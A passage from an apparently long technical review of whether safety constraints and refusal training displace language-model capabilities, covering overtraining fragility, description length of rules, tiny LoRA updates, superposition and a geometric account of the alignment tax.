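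SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, helps separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the learning rate, because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens before falling. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured the damage from rounding at different points in training. The damage rose early, stayed roughly flat for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They then trained their own models of 160 million parameters on between 10 and 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had fallen, rounding did similar damage to all of these models, despite the tenfold difference in data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues conclude that the learning-rate schedule explains most of what Kumar and colleagues had attributed to the amount of data. Rofin and colleagues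 found that SmolLM3 also forgot much more after fine-tuning if it started from a version saved after the learning rate had begun to fall.

Limited capacity could still explain the sudden fragility. SmolLM3's loss also fell when its learning rate did, so perhaps smaller steps let the model store fine details that larger ones kept erasing. The model would then have become fragile because it had filled up. Timing alone can't rule this out, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on the learning rate is correlational.

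A stronger test is to compare models of the same size that predict text equally well. Watts and colleagues did this by changing the training method. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks parameters that have a low loss and whose neighbours do too, while ordinary training seeks only the low loss. At each step, the method moves the parameters a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. The resulting model has low sharpness, meaning its loss rises slowly when its parameters move.

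Watts and colleagues fine-tuned two models on computer code, each with 60 million parameters and 192 billion training tokens. Both learned the code equally well, but loss on general text rose by 0.5 in the ordinary model and by 0.1 in the model with low sharpness. The low-sharpness model also forgot less when they matched the two kinds of model for loss before fine-tuning, so it had not simply learned less to begin with. They then took a billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more with the low-sharpness method. This reduced the benchmark points lost to fine-tuning by 31 per cent on one mathematics dataset, 22 per cent on another and 35 per cent on instruction-following, but they report no improvement on a dataset about music. It also reduced the damage from rounding to 4 bits by 40 per cent.

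If the ordinary models had forgotten because they lacked spare capacity, an equally large model that knew as much should have forgotten as much. Two models with equal losses may still store different amounts, since one might hold more memorised detail that doesn't help on new text. But losing that detail would not raise the loss on general text, which is the measure Watts and colleagues used.

Overtraining is therefore mainly evidence of sensitivity, so it is a form of interference. The learning rate is probably not the whole cause, because in the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues it fell to zero in every model, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. Watts and colleagues found that sharpness grew with more training under both methods, though more slowly under theirs. Lack of room might contribute to this remaining effect, but no experiment here isolates its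 effect.

### What it costs to add to a full model

The evidence that trained models have spare capacity and the evidence that they have little are easier to reconcile if "full" means that storing something new requires discarding something old. Training reduces the average loss, so a well-trained model should keep the information that reduces it most and drop the rest. If a full model then has to store one more bit, it can replace the least valuable bit it holds, with very little increase in average loss.

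Li's account of rare facts suggests which bits might be least valuable. He describes each model as having a rough frequency cutoff. It recalls facts that appear more often than this in its training text and misses the rarer ones. The model would then first lose facts just above the cutoff, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. But "valuable" here means useful for predicting text. A rare interaction between two drugs might contribute almost nothing to the average loss and still matter a great deal to the person who asks about it, and a benchmark might never reveal that the model had lost it.

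The scaling law that Kumar and colleagues build on gives a rough estimate of how much the loss rises when a rule takes up capacity. The part of the loss that depends on model size is A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters and A and α are fitted constants. Reducing N by a small fraction ε raises this part by a fraction of about αε. If a behavioural rule took a million bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would use about one part in 29,000 of the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. If α is below 1, losing that much capacity would raise the size-dependent part of the loss by less than 0.004 per cent, which no benchmark could detect. A thousand such rules with nothing in common would take about 3.5 per cent of the capacity, and the increase in loss would begin to matter.

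This estimate is a best case. The scaling law is based on models that were each trained from scratch at their own size, so training could determine what each one kept. Fine-tuning on safety examples alone can't make that selection well, because those examples contain no information about which old bits matter least. It may overwrite something valuable and leave a trivial fact, such as a museum's founding year, untouched, whether or not the model is full.

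## How many bits a narrow constraint needs

The million bits per rule in that estimate was only an illustration, and the pessimist's argument depends on the real value of k, the information a constraint adds. Direct measurements of k for prohibitions are scarce. Better measurements exist for skills and for how much information a small update can hold.

### Description length, given a model

The description length of a behaviour is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It defines a task T as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the answers. C(T) is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen target score on T, and C(T|θ) is the length of the shortest program that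 reaches the same score with access to θ, the weights of a trained model.

For school mathematics, C(T) is presumably very large, because the program would have to understand English. Given a model that already reads English and can do arithmetic, the program might need little more than an instruction to show the working. A constraint such as "Refuse to help build a bomb, and answer everything else as before" is also a task with a scoring rule, and C(T|θ) is the smallest possible k for it.

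Nobody can compute C(T|θ) exactly. Proving that a 5,000-bit program is the shortest requires showing that every shorter one fails, and no general method can tell which of those will ever stop running. But any program that works gives an upper bound, since the shortest one can't be longer. Similarly, a 100-megabyte fine-tuning update that makes a model refuse shows that refusal needs at most 100 megabytes, though it could need only a tiny fraction of that.

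The training data often gives a tighter bound. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) imagine two people who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training procedure. Alice has the training examples with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, compressed with the model's current predictions, and both update their copies after each one. They end up with the same trained model without Alice sending any weights. So the new weights contain no more new information than the compressed examples and the program that runs the training, even if every parameter has changed.

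This sets an upper limit on k for a real case of safety training. The 4 million tokens that Sun and colleagues used hold about 15 million bits, at the rate of 3.7 bits per token given above for web-scale text. Their 7-billion-parameter model can store about 25 billion bits, so the training added information equal to at most 0.06 per cent of its capacity.

### Programs of a few kilobytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs for three tasks: school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), translation from English to French, and IFEval, whose requests come with rules such as "do not use commas". They used three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. A program's length was the size of its Python script plus any data or weights that it loaded, and standard software libraries were free. They built the programs in three ways:

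- **Prompts.** The program holds a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of each question.
- **Training data.** The program holds compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- **Added weights.** The program holds a trained LoRA addition and attaches it to the model.

Prompts made the best very short programs, training data the best medium-length ones, and added weights the best long ones.

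Before any adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model to 72.2 per cent. Much of that length is probably overhead, since the script for the prompting methods alone takes up 3,704 bits. With 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), the same model reached 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. IFEval needed longer programs, and the best scores took a little over 10 million bits.

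Some of these bounds are very loose. SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of 50 billion bits, the size of all its weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the whole training set at about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pre-trained models with post-trained ones, which developers had fine-tuned for release. The pre-trained Olmo3 with 7 billion parameters needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference, partly because, as they point out, the developers had included training data for both benchmarks in post-training.

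Post-training had therefore already put the necessary information into the weights. Even 25 million bits is only about 0.1 per cent of what a 7-billion-parameter model can store, and the model has to learn the general ability to follow stated rules only once. After that, a new rule may require few more bits than the words that state it. If a model reliably obeys a 50-word instruction in its prompt, that instruction is a program for the constraint. It has about 300 characters, or 2,400 bits before compression, so C(T|θ) is at most a few thousand bits. Training the same rule into the weights may well use more bits than that, because training doesn't minimise the length of the description.

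### Thirteen trained parameters

The smallest update so far comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Ordinary LoRA can't go very low. Even at rank 1 it trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because each added matrix has to be as long as the one it modifies. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix W with

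W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of W and describe the few directions along which W acts most strongly (two in the main experiments). Each P is a small, fixed random matrix that mixes those directions. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many weight matrices can share them, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one. Anyone with the original model and the random seed can rebuild the whole update from these numbers.

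Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. With 13 trained parameters of 16 bits each, 26 bytes in all, it scored 91 per cent. The paper gives two scores for the untrained model, 76 per cent and, from another team's tests, 88.2 per cent, so the gain was either about 15 points or about 3, depending on which baseline is used.

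A second set of runs, on harder problems, suggests that the effect is real. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1. Fine-tuning all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2, so training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. The 40.3 and 55.2 scores again come from the other team.

The counting bound limits thirteen 16-bit numbers to 208 bits of information about the training problems, or about 1/36 of a bit per problem. That is too little for a table of answers, and it is hard to see how it could be enough for a method of solving word problems, so the model must have nearly had the skill already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge and changed only its style, for instance by writing longer answers, which others have found to help in mathematics.

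This result doesn't show that learning to reason takes 208 bits. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Small updates also worked better on larger models, and all the tests were in mathematics.

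The training method mattered a great deal. When they used supervised fine-tuning on example solutions, 13 parameters gave 83 per cent and 120 gave 84, compared with 95 for reinforcement learning with 120. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. They argue that this method penalises the model for every token that differs from the example, so a small update has to use its few bits for wording as well as for getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, each right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so three passes over 7,500 problems with four answers each supply at most 90,000 bits. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work with a similar argument, in which reinforcement learning with LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning even at the lowest ranks.

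### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

The intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning task, which Aghajanyan and colleagues studied, is roughly the smallest number of adjustable numbers that training needs to get most of the benefit of adjusting the whole model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) estimates something close to it by training a random selection of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95 per cent of it took thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters hold at most 160,000 bits.

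Such small numbers are possible when fine-tuning elicits a capability the model already has. Donoway and colleagues propose a way to distinguish this from teaching a new capability. They count the bits needed to send the training answers, then subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. The difference, which they call excess description length, is the information extracted in training that also helps on new cases.

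Suppose a model learns from 100 examples whether to refuse or answer. It guesses on the first ten, so each of those labels takes 1 bit to encode. By then it has learned the rule, and each of the other 90 labels takes only 0.1 bits. The total is 10 + 9 = 19 bits. The finished model would encode the labels of 100 new examples in 10 bits, so the excess description length is 19 − 10 = 9 bits.

A single example can supply most of the information needed to specify a narrow constraint. If a model treats 1,000 rules as equally likely, choosing one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and an example that fits only one of the rules is enough to identify it. Donoway and colleagues offer this as a toy model of elicitation. *Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to real models and found that a few bits in a single example were often enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching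 a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Donoway and colleagues note that models usually learn the format of an answer before its substance. When a model is trained to refuse, the loss on safety examples may therefore fall quickly because the model has learned the phrase "I can't help with that" but not yet when to use it.

### How much a LoRA addition can hold

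Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much LoRA adapters can store, using the random-token method behind the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. They froze the model so that only the adapter could learn the random sequences. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters of higher rank stored more per parameter than those of rank 1. An adapter on the feed-forward layers stored about one and a half times as much as one of equal size on the attention layers.

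Their largest model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, gives a useful ratio. A rank-1 adapter on all its linear layers has 1.15 million parameters. Trained on 6,400 sequences, or 4.5 million bits, it stored 51 per cent of them:

- 1.15 million parameters × 2.0 bits = 2.3 million bits in the adapter
- 1.5 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 5.4 billion bits in the model
- 2.3 million ÷ 5.4 billion = about 0.04 per cent

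The first figure is a lower bound because the amount stored was still rising when training stopped. Training the half-billion-parameter version four times as long raised the amount stored from 2.22 to 2.53 bits per parameter. Even if the adapter matched the best rate on the small model, the ratio would stay below 0.1 per cent.

An adapter kept separate from the model uses none of the model's storage, because it has its own parameters. But developers often merge the adapter into the model's original matrices, and the same parameters then have to store both the constraint and the general skills.

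Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, once with supervised training and once with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to each question. Both methods raised accuracy from 77 per cent to about 94 or 95. The researchers estimated how much the adapter had stored about the particular examples by measuring how much better it compressed those answers than unseen ones, then subtracting the same gap for adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, the adapter stored about 193 bits with supervised training and 57 with GRPO, out of a capacity of several million. These figures exclude what the adapters learned about addition in general.

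The difference was much larger for arbitrary facts. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in another training set, such as a two-digit number for a particular user. Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the bits in two-digit codes and 60 per cent of those in eight-digit codes. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a code correctly, so it received almost no reward. Reinforcement learning adds little information when the model can already produce the right behaviour, and for the same reason it is a poor way to teach a list of facts.

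### The price of an arbitrary list

The rules that cost most for their size are those without a pattern. Suppose a model must treat 1,000 particular cases out of a billion differently from the rest, and nothing else distinguishes them. Numbering the billion cases takes about 30 bits per number, so writing out the list takes 30,000 bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 8,500. The exact cost is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose m cases from N, which for a short list is close to

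m × log₂(eN/m) = 1,000 × log₂(e × 10⁶) ≈ 21,400 bits

where e is about 2.718. That is 21 kilobits, or less than 3 kilobytes. The rank-1 adapter above could hold about a hundred such lists, and one list would take 0.0004 per cent of the capacity of the model it was attached to.

Some of these bits are needed to make the rule precise. If the rule were allowed to catch one ordinary case in a thousand by mistake, the minimum would fall to about 1,000 × log₂ 1,000, or 10,000 bits. But the rule would then wrongly refuse a million of the billion cases, so it would no longer be narrow.

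Training would need more capacity than the minimum. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, the list would need about 27,000 parameters. Training would also need to repeat the list. In the experiment with planted codes, supervised training stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code when the code appeared once in the training set, and 18.9 bits when it appeared four times.

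Excess description length would not count the room that the list of exceptions takes up. Knowing some of the exceptions doesn't help to predict the others, so by that measure the model has learned nothing, as Donoway and colleagues show for random labels.

### From skills to prohibitions

Most of these measurements concern skills, which are scored by averaging over typical inputs, whereas a prohibition applies to rare ones. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average by only πΔ. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the rule saves 5 bits on each, the average improves by 0.0005 bits. A test on ordinary traffic would barely show whether the model had learned the rule, so k has to be estimated on the inputs the rule applies to. A prohibition also requires a higher success rate. A score of 72 per cent on school mathematics is respectable,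 but few developers would accept a model that refused only 72 per cent of requests for bombs, and a rule that has to hold against every possible wording could need far more bits.

Direct evidence on prohibitions also suggests that they need only small updates. Researchers have found that refusal depends on a small number of directions or weights in a model, and some have trained it with LoRA at rank 1. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) picked out the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts and trained only shared adjustments to groups of them. With about 400,000 trained parameters on average, they cut the success rate of attempts to trick text models into harmful answers from 44.5 to 1.1 per cent. Those parameters hold at most 6.4 million bits at 16 bits each, and would hold about 800,000 at the 2 bits each that Tan and colleagues measured. But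 these models had already had safety training, so the figures apply to strengthening refusal and are weaker evidence of how many bits are needed to create it.

Other safety updates are far larger. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used LoRA at rank 128, about 5 per cent of the model's parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would be some 400 million, a thousand times as many as in *NeST*. The rank followed earlier work, and like any working update, this one sets only an upper bound on how many parameters refusal needs.

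A bigger reservation is that a rule takes few bits only if the model already has the concept the rule refers to, since C(T|θ) depends on θ. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their methods to an Olmo3 model with random weights, the best mathematics score was 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pre-trained model. Yet Tan and colleagues found that adapters on a random network stored as many bits as those on a pre-trained one, once training could adjust the overall scale of the network's outputs. Pre-training therefore makes a short update sufficient by supplying the concepts, rather than by increasing how much an adapter can store.

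A rule against discussing a company's unannounced products would need at least as many bits as a list of those products, and a rule that depended on an unfamiliar branch of chemistry would require the model to learn some of that chemistry first. In both cases, most of the k bits would encode the knowledge that the rule depends on.

Even if k is correct and very small, skills can still suffer, because the number of bits in an update doesn't limit how many outputs it changes. TinyLoRA's 26 bytes changed how a model answered mathematics problems on six benchmarks. *CSULoRA* (2026) warns that small low-rank updates can also substantially alter the refusals a model has already learned. Tan and colleagues used a single number to scale a network's outputs. In the extreme case, setting that number to zero would take only a few bits, but it would make every token equally likely and destroy every skill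 the model has. The ceiling of 0.06 per cent on Sun and colleagues' safety training therefore limits how much the training wrote into the model, but not how much it erased.

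## How behaviours share the same dimensions

A small update can have wide effects because all of a network's behaviours depend on the same internal signals. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The length of the list is the layer's dimension, which is 4,096 in some models with about 8 billion parameters. The next layer gets all its information about the text from these vectors. We can't work out from the number of bits in a vector how many properties of a text it can represent at once, or how much adding another property interferes with the rest.

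### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a property a feature, though they admit that the term is hard to define. An example would be "this request is about weapons". In their account, each feature has its own direction, a vector Wᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Arithmetic on word vectors provides some support for this. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The next layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

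A space of D dimensions can contain at most D directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with D. A network can use these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It causes crosstalk, meaning that a feature that is present also produces a faint reading of features that are absent.

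Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.1, 0.995). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.1. If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Reading A correctly gives 1, but reading B gives 0.1. The next layer can remove this false signal by subtracting 0.2 from each reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves a true signal at 0.8. But in a wider layer, ten other features might each overlap with B by 0.1. If all ten are present at once, the false reading of B is 1.0, and no threshold can separate it from a real one. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at the same time.

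Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, and the others have −0.81. The network sets negative outputs to zero, so only neighbouring features interfere with each other.

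Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides some evidence from language models. The last matrix in a language model has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so more than fifty thousand rows may have to share a few thousand dimensions. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions. Random directions have the same average, which gives a typical overlap of 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. However, Liu and colleagues measured tokens, and features such as "this request is harmful" may be packed differently.

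### Shares of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. This feature capacity is a different quantity from storage capacity in bits. For feature i it is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If every direction has length 1, the formula becomes 1 divided by (1 + the sum of squared overlaps with other features). A feature at right angles to all the others has a feature capacity of 1, a whole dimension. Each member of an opposite pair has ½. Each corner of the pentagon has 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, and the five corners together have 2, the number of dimensions available. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed D.

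Features therefore share a fixed total capacity, and giving more to one leaves less for the others. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for feature A than for feature B, moving some from B to A lowers the total loss. At the lowest loss, no such move remains, so a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than this common amount, and it gets a whole dimension if even the last small amount reduces the loss by more.

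Whether features share dimensions depends on how often they occur. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a small network that has to add up the squares of many independent inputs, each weighted by its importance. The result depends on the inputs' kurtosis, which is the average of their fourth power after scaling them to a variance of 1. For a feature that is either absent or present at one fixed strength, with either sign equally likely, the kurtosis is 1 divided by the fraction of inputs that contain it. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, a network with D dimensions gives one to each of the D most important features and none to the rest, so adding an important feature would push out another completely. If the kurtosis is above 3, features can share dimensions, and a new one can take a little capacity from each of the others.

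With N equally important features sharing D dimensions, each gets D/N. The effect of adding one more depends heavily on the size of the network:

| Dimensions | Features | Share of each feature | Sum of squared overlaps with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | from 6 to 7 | from 0.50 to 0.43 | from 1 to 1.33 |
| 5,000 | from 10,000 to 10,001 | from 0.50 to 0.49995 | from 1 to 1.0002 |

The new feature takes roughly half a dimension in both networks. In the small network, six features share the loss, and the crosstalk on each, measured by the squared overlaps, rises by a third. In the large one, ten thousand features share it, and the crosstalk on each rises by 0.02 per cent. The old features in the large network do lose something, but no benchmark could detect a change this small.

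A safety feature might matter more than the others. In the larger network, the formula from Scherlis and colleagues gives a feature a whole dimension once it is about twice as important as the rest. Adding one such feature would leave 4,999 dimensions for the 10,000 old features, reducing each one's share from 0.5 to 0.4999. Adding a thousand features that each took a whole dimension would reduce it to 0.40. By this measure, a single constraint takes very little capacity from the old features, but a large number of constraints would take a substantial amount.

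This calculation assumes that all the old features are equally important. If they aren't, adding a new feature raises the threshold for getting any capacity, and an old feature that was just above it loses all its capacity. The calculation also assumes that training finds the best arrangement for old and new features together, which fine-tuning on safety examples alone may not do.

### Using features costs more than storing them

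To follow a constraint, the network must act on a direction for "harmful request" as well as represent it. The simplest rule combines two features with a logical AND, such as "refuse if the text is about explosives and the user wants instructions". If x and y are 1 when their features are present and 0 when they are absent, one neuron can compute x AND y by adding them, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. At one neuron per pair, covering all pairs of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

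*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random selection of features and activates when at least two of them are present. To check for a particular pair, the network averages the neurons connected to both features. If both features are present, all of those neurons are active. If either is absent, only a few are active, as long as few other features are present. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about m^(2/3) neurons can cover all pairs of m features, even when the features are in superposition. With extra layers to correct errors, a network of width d can emulate a logical circuit of width d^1.5 over many layers.

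Networks may not need to learn this exact design. Hänni and colleagues proved that later layers can read off the ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights, at least when each input feature has its own dimension.

This compression has a limit. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the network size it requires by counting parameter settings, much as one can limit how many labels a network can store. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, with its parameters determining which list. Each list needs a different parameter setting. A single set of m′ ANDs can be listed in m′! orders, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must be at least proportional to m′ log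 m′. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so n must be at least proportional to √(m′ log m′), which means n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The bound has the same form if the network is allowed some mistakes, and Adler and Shavit give a design that comes within a logarithmic factor of it.

For a width of 4,096, n^1.5 is about 262,000 and n²/log₂ n is about 1.4 million. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so we can't use these figures to judge whether a particular model is near its limit. The bound also doesn't apply to computing all pairs, because that task is always the same and the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

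By contrast, the number of features that n neurons can merely represent grows exponentially with n, so a network will probably run out of parameters before it runs out of directions. But adding one rule takes few bits if the model already has the features that the rule combines. Adler and Shavit mention that researchers identified about twelve million features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they had probably missed far more. Choosing two features out of twelve million takes about 46 bits, and having a thousand times as many features to choose from would raise this only to 66. A real constraint probably combines more than two features, but it would have to combine a great many before the number of bits became a problem.

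*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies toy networks that compute ANDs. From the gap between how much a network can represent and how much it can compute, it concludes that models are probably under strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible. If so, each neuron takes part in many computations. A new rule may need only 46 bits, but writing them into shared neurons can disturb whatever else those neurons compute.

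### A geometry of the alignment tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, defines the alignment tax mathematically by treating features as directions. The theory covers one layer, whose activations are vectors of dimension d. Moving the activations along the safety direction, a vector v of length 1, makes the model safer. Each capability has a direction c, also of length 1, along which its score rises fastest. Safety training shifts the activations by a vector δ whose length can't exceed a budget B. The budget stands in for the penalty that many training methods place on KL divergence from the original model. To a first approximation, the gain in safety is ΔS = v · δ and the change in capability is ΔC = c · δ.

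With one capability, everything depends on the angle α between v and c. We can choose axes so that v = (1, 0) and c = (cos α, sin α), and write δ = (x, y). Any part of δ outside this plane would use up budget without changing either score. The safety gain is then ΔS = x, and the change in capability is ΔC = x cos α + y sin α. Solving the second equation for y and substituting the result into the budget constraint x² + y² ≤ B² gives

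(x − ΔC cos α)² ≤ sin²α × (B² − ΔC²)

The largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is therefore

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

Young calls this curve the frontier. If capability must not change, ΔC is zero and the largest safety gain is B sin α.

For several capabilities, Young defines the tax rate as τ = ‖Pv‖², where P projects a vector onto the capability subspace, the space spanned by all the capability directions. This is the fraction of v's squared length that lies inside the subspace. The part of v outside it has length √(1 − τ). Spending the whole budget along that part changes no capability and gives a tax-free safety gain of B√(1 − τ). With one capability, τ is cos²α:

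| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.03 | 98.5 per cent of B |
| 45° | 0.50 | 71 per cent of B |
| 10° | 0.97 | 17 per cent of B |

Young then divides τ into two parts. Some overlaps come from the tasks themselves and would remain in a model of unlimited width. Persuasive writing and manipulation, for example, may both depend on modelling the reader's beliefs and anticipating objections. The squares of these overlaps add up to an intrinsic part, τ₀. Other overlaps are accidents of packing many features into d dimensions. If m′ capabilities have only accidental overlaps with v, and their directions are random, they span m′ of the d dimensions and on average contain a fraction m′/d of v's squared length. So, roughly,

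τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

For 100 such capabilities in 4,096 dimensions, the packing part is 0.024. With no intrinsic part, the tax-free gain would be 98.8 per cent of B. Doubling the width would halve the packing part to 0.012, but doubling the number of capabilities too would bring it back to 0.024 (200/8,192). Greater width therefore helps only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width.

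The packing part resembles displacement because it comes from a shortage of dimensions and a wider network can reduce it. The intrinsic part resembles a built-in conflict less closely. In Young's other example, knowledge of advanced chemistry overlaps with the ability to reason about dangerous compounds. A model could use the same chemistry for both and still refuse only the dangerous requests, without losing any harmless skill.

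### What the tax rate leaves out

The tax rate squares the overlap, so it does not depend on the sign. At an angle of 80°, v and c point partly the same way. If training uses its whole budget on safety, so that δ = Bv, safety rises by B and capability rises by B cos α = 0.17B. Holding capability fixed would then give up a little safety to prevent a gain in capability. At 100°, the tax rate is also 0.03, but the same update lowers capability by 0.17B.

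The difference is clearest at τ = 1. If there is a single capability and its direction is the same as v, Young's formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Capability falls as safety rises only if the two directions are opposite, yet Young writes that any gain in safety at τ = 1 requires a loss of capability. Young partly allows for the first case in a corollary on "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety. The tax rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are coupled, and only the signed overlap v · c predicts whether a skill will get worse.

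The tax rate τ also depends on how many capabilities someone chooses to protect. If 4,096 capabilities have independent directions in 4,096 dimensions, they span the whole space, so τ is 1 and the tax-free gain is zero. A network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so preserving every feature exactly would always give this result. But the average loss can be close to zero even when τ is 1. If the directions are random, a full push towards safety changes each capability by only about B/64, and about half of the changes are improvements.

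For narrow constraints, the biggest limitation may be that the theory uses a single shift δ for all inputs. Young explains that real training shifts the activations differently for each input, and that δ is the average. Training a rule that applies to one request in 10,000 could shift the activations strongly for that request and hardly at all for the others. Mathematics questions would then hardly be affected, whatever the angle between the mathematics and safety directions. The network would need to compute when the rule applies, which is the kind of AND that Hänni and colleagues describe. The theory better fits training that changes a model's general manner, such as making it more cautious about everything.

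Young also assumes that safety and capability correspond to directions. The theory describes only small changes, because larger ones may rotate the directions themselves. The paper reports no experiments of its own. Young says that five earlier findings fit the theory, including results on low-rank training and on training in the null space (changing only directions that the protected skills don't use), but doesn't count them as evidence because they would fit any theory with a continuous range between full trade-off and independence.

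Young proposes comparing the tax on each task across models of different widths. A tax that falls with width would indicate accidental overlap, and one that levels off would indicate intrinsic overlap. The prompting experiment by Askell and colleagues showed that comparisons by size can mislead, and this one could too. A more direct test would measure the signed overlaps before safety training and check whether they predict which skills get better or worse.

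### The search for a safety subspace

If safety occupied its own set of directions, developers could train it without changing other behaviours and protect it from later training. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set in five open Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each model's original weights from its weights after alignment training, then ranked the directions of change in each weight matrix by size. If any small set of directions contains safety, it should be the largest ones.

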